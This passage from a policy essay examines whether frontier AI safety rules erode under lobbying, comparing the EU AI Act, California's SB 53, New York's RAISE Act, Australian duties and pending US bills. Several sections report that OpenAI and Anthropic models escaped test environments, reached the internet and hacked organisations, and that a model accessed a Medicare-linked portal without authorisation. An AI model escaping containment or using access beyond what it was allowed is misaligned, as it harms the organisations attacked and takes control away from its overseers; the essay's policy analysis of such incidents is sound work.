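Rounds of negotiation and revision are frequent. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models went through negotiations between Parliament and the Council, three public drafts of the code of practice, and the 2026 amendments. The Commission plans to evaluate the whole Act in 2029.

Some changes do pass with little notice. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). Three months after Governor Newsom signed the law, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees qualify for that protection.

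But the largest losses in the United States happened in public. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 followed a national argument about the bill. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that controversy. Firms can evidently defeat a requirement even when the public is paying attention.

### A few firms with much of the knowledge

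The premise that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise is the hardest to dispute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, accepts it. The law therefore lets these companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and public bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

The states have very few staff to carry out verification. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The RAISE Act was due to take effect a little over three months later.

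Some of the experts who advise governments on AI rules go on to work for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53. He then helped to write the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Experts also move into government. Michael Chen, who helped to write the Carnegie report, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't show that anyone slanted their advice, but they suggest that the pool of people who understand these rules is small.

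AI firms disagree with one another about safety requirements. Meta refused to sign the EU code, while its main rivals signed. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The month before, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation.

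OpenAI had self-interested reasons to make such a request. It was already rewriting its own safety rules after the breakout, so a legal duty would require little extra work from it and would bind its competitors. It also defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information, so the law would not cover plenty of other dangerous behaviour during training. Still, OpenAI asked for more regulation, which is not what the erosion argument predicts the best-informed firms will do.

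### What access buys

Logeart found that comments on draft EU acts were somewhat more successful when the sender had met senior officials. But a comment could count as successful if it led to a clearer definition or even a stricter clause, so the finding provides little evidence on whether access weakens safety rules.

New York's RAISE Act is a more direct case. Legislators passed it in June 2025. After lobbying from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back, as Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed the original bill in December, on the understanding that legislators would make her changes the following year. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main changes: a $500 million revenue threshold in place of thresholds based on computing costs, lower penalties, and a new oversight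 office. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York's RAISE Act is probably the clearest example of dilution among the frontier laws, though the deal that weakened it also gave the state a dedicated supervisor. Lobbying may not be the only reason for the changes. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that President Trump ordered challenges to burdensome state AI laws eight days before Governor Hochul signed the act, and that the act closely follows California's law. Hochul may have thought a law similar to California's would be easier to defend.

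In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, following the recommendations of the governor's expert working group, as he describes in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, industry lobbying had weakened the bill by the time it became law in September, and legislators had traded away some safety and liability provisions. The final requirement was weaker than the July version but went further than the June bill, so anyone who wants to show erosion has to justify the starting point, as with preference attainment.

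### Whether cuts come back

The claim that governments seldom restore what they cut is the weakest of the four. Legislators left compulsory outside evaluation out of the AI Act, but the chairs of the code restored it for companies that sign. California's SB 53 omits the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. But *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. His office calls them the first American standards for outside audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

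Federal policy has moved the same way. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Australia dropped its proposed AI requirements but later introduced others. In September 2024, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including general-purpose models. Its later National AI Plan promised to monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise", with A$29.9 million for a safety institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. In July 2026, the government changed course and announced national standards in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. Mandatory duties for frontier developers followed in November.

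Some of these duties have only partly come back. The EU's version is voluntary, the White House's depends on one administration's willingness to keep it, and Australia's is still only a plan. The examples are also a biased sample, because duties that disappear for good make no news. A fair test would list every duty that legislators or officials deleted from a frontier AI bill or draft, then check several years later how many had returned and in what legal form. Until someone does that, these examples show only that a deleted duty can return.

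### Accidents, easy duties and changes of government

Most of the recent additions followed an accident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health system. After OpenAI reported this, the government commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another concerned criminal penalties for egregious breaches. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new duties as the government's response to the Medicare incident.

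The effect extended beyond Australia. In Washington, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who are from opposing parties, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hochul said New York might also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

So accidents can lead to large additions to safety requirements, and the erosion argument depends most on this not happening. The additions may still shrink once the alarm fades, but the breakouts of summer 2026 are too recent for anyone to know.

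Less encouragingly, some requirements may last because they demand little of developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage severe risks. The largest developers already had such documents, so they have little reason to spend money fighting the requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and that compulsory transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments.

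A rule that requires a company to follow its own safety framework is only as strict as that framework, so the company can weaken the requirement by loosening the document, without any consultation, draft or vote. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes, so outsiders can at least see when this happens.

Finally, governments sometimes deregulate on their own initiative. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department, following President Biden's Executive Order 14110, proposed a rule that would have made developers of the largest models report regularly on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The Republican Party platform had promised the repeal two months before the department published the draft rule, so companies' comments on the draft can't have caused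 it. Lobbying may have shaped the platform, but that is a different argument from one about technical rounds and private access.

The same administration now supervises frontier models quite closely. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A policy that changes this much in under two years looks unstable, and instability is harder to plan for than steady erosion.

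### Five requirements compared

| Requirement | Legal form | Rounds of reopening | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | EU regulation, with detail in a voluntary code | The 2026 amendments left them almost unchanged | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Expanded in July 2025 and cut before adoption; OpenAI asked for stricter rules in August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
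| New York's RAISE Act | State law | Passed in June 2025, then rewritten at the governor's request by March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Draft regulation under a presidential order | Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 | Never took effect |
| Australia's mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 | Government proposal | Monitoring instead in 2025; new standards in July 2026; frontier duties in November 2026 | Announced, with no bill yet |

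Governments kept the three requirements that had become law and abandoned the two that had not, though Australia later returned with a different version. This is what one would expect if legal form matters, since a president can rescind an order in a day but repealing a statute takes a majority in a legislature. However, five prominent cases can't prove it, and the surviving laws are young. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect.

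Australia's plan is still exposed in the same way as its predecessor. In July the government expected to bring legislation on its new standards to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. It gave no date for a bill when it announced the frontier duties in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Developers therefore have at least one more chance to argue about the wording.

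Safety requirements are somewhat more durable when several places have similar laws. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard among the three states. If they do, weakening one state's law would change little as long as the other two kept theirs. A federal law that overrides all three would remove this protection. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

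### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

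The Commission's first test concerns the summer's breakouts. Anthropic, too, had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

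Any case will depend on whether the Act applies to the breakouts. They took place during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. But under the article on systemic risk, developers must assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

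Whether the exemption covers a model that breaks out of a test and hacks a company matters more than the size of any fine. If it does, the duty to manage systemic risks will remain in the law but will not apply at a stage where serious harm has already occurred. If the Commission's broader reading prevails, the duty will be stricter in practice than many developers had assumed. Either change would happen without legislators voting to amend the law.

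California has the same gap. None of the July breakouts triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The state had no violation to act on because of how legislators had defined an incident. New York's definition seems likely to have a similar effect, because it counts a loss of control over a model when that causes death or bodily injury. A stolen database would not meet that test, although the law's other categories might apply in some cases.

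New York has at least begun to build an enforcement system. Its oversight office opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny points out. There is good reason to keep some reports secret, such as those that describe unpatched security holes. But the exemption will also make it hard for journalists and researchers to find out whether the state received a report and did nothing.

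### The bills before Congress

Three federal bills would add much stronger requirements. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
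| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a considerable gain for supporters of state regulation, since the FRONTIER Act's July version promised one national standard. The change also lost the bill the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version.

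The bills are a long way from becoming law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. Even if the SAFE AI Act passes, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The EU's experience with its high-risk duties suggests that such a gap gives opponents time to ask for a delay, though EU legislators had a better reason than most to grant one, because the technical standards were late.

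### Which procedural safeguards have evidence behind them

Reformers hope that procedural safeguards can make it harder to weaken safety requirements quietly. The ideal evidence would compare how long similar requirements last with and without a given safeguard. Most of the existing evidence comes from case studies, which support some safeguards better than others.

Publishing drafts is the best-supported safeguard. While the EU code was being written, commenters objected to a passage that steered attention away from violations of fundamental rights, and the chairs removed it. The commenters could object only because the draft was public. Publication comes too late to guard against changes that lobbyists win before a draft appears, and Yackee's study of American transport rules suggests that such early lobbying can matter. A text can also become stricter without another published draft, as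 the final EU code did in several places after the last version the public saw.

Written reasons make changes to a requirement easier to trace, but there is little sign that they prevent those changes. A duty to give reasons probably protects a requirement best where commenters can challenge a bad explanation in court, as in the United States. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues is an example of a fuller account. They published a draft in March 2025, collected feedback through a form, and gave a chapter of the final version to the criticisms and the changes they had made. But the report was advice, so companies had less reason to contest its wording than they would a statute's.

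*Disclosed meetings* help outsiders detect unequal access but may not reduce it. The organisations at the Commission's closed roundtable on sustainability rules made up 0.5 per cent of those on the EU's lobbying register but accounted for more than a tenth of the lobby meetings the Commission had published since December 2024. Kergueno and colleagues could calculate this only because the Commission has to disclose such meetings, but disclosure had not prevented the imbalance. Members of the European Parliament, unlike Commission officials, have no exemption for meetings they call to gather information, and they must publish even their meetings with unregistered groups. Extending that rule to the Commission would close a gap, but officials and lobbyists might respond by moving more conversations to junior staff, whose meetings go unrecorded.

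*Fixed review dates* have the least supporting evidence and could do harm. They help keep rules from becoming obsolete. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need a way to update thresholds, and to replace the underlying measure when it stops working. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to revise its definitions of the models and developers it covers. But every scheduled review also gives companies that want the rule weakened a date to prepare for, and they are more likely than a small charity to have staff available then.

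How long a requirement lasts depends heavily on what happens if the review produces no agreement. Under a sunset clause, the requirement expires unless legislators renew it, so opponents can end it by blocking the renewal vote. If the requirement instead continues until legislators change it, opponents have to win a vote to change it.
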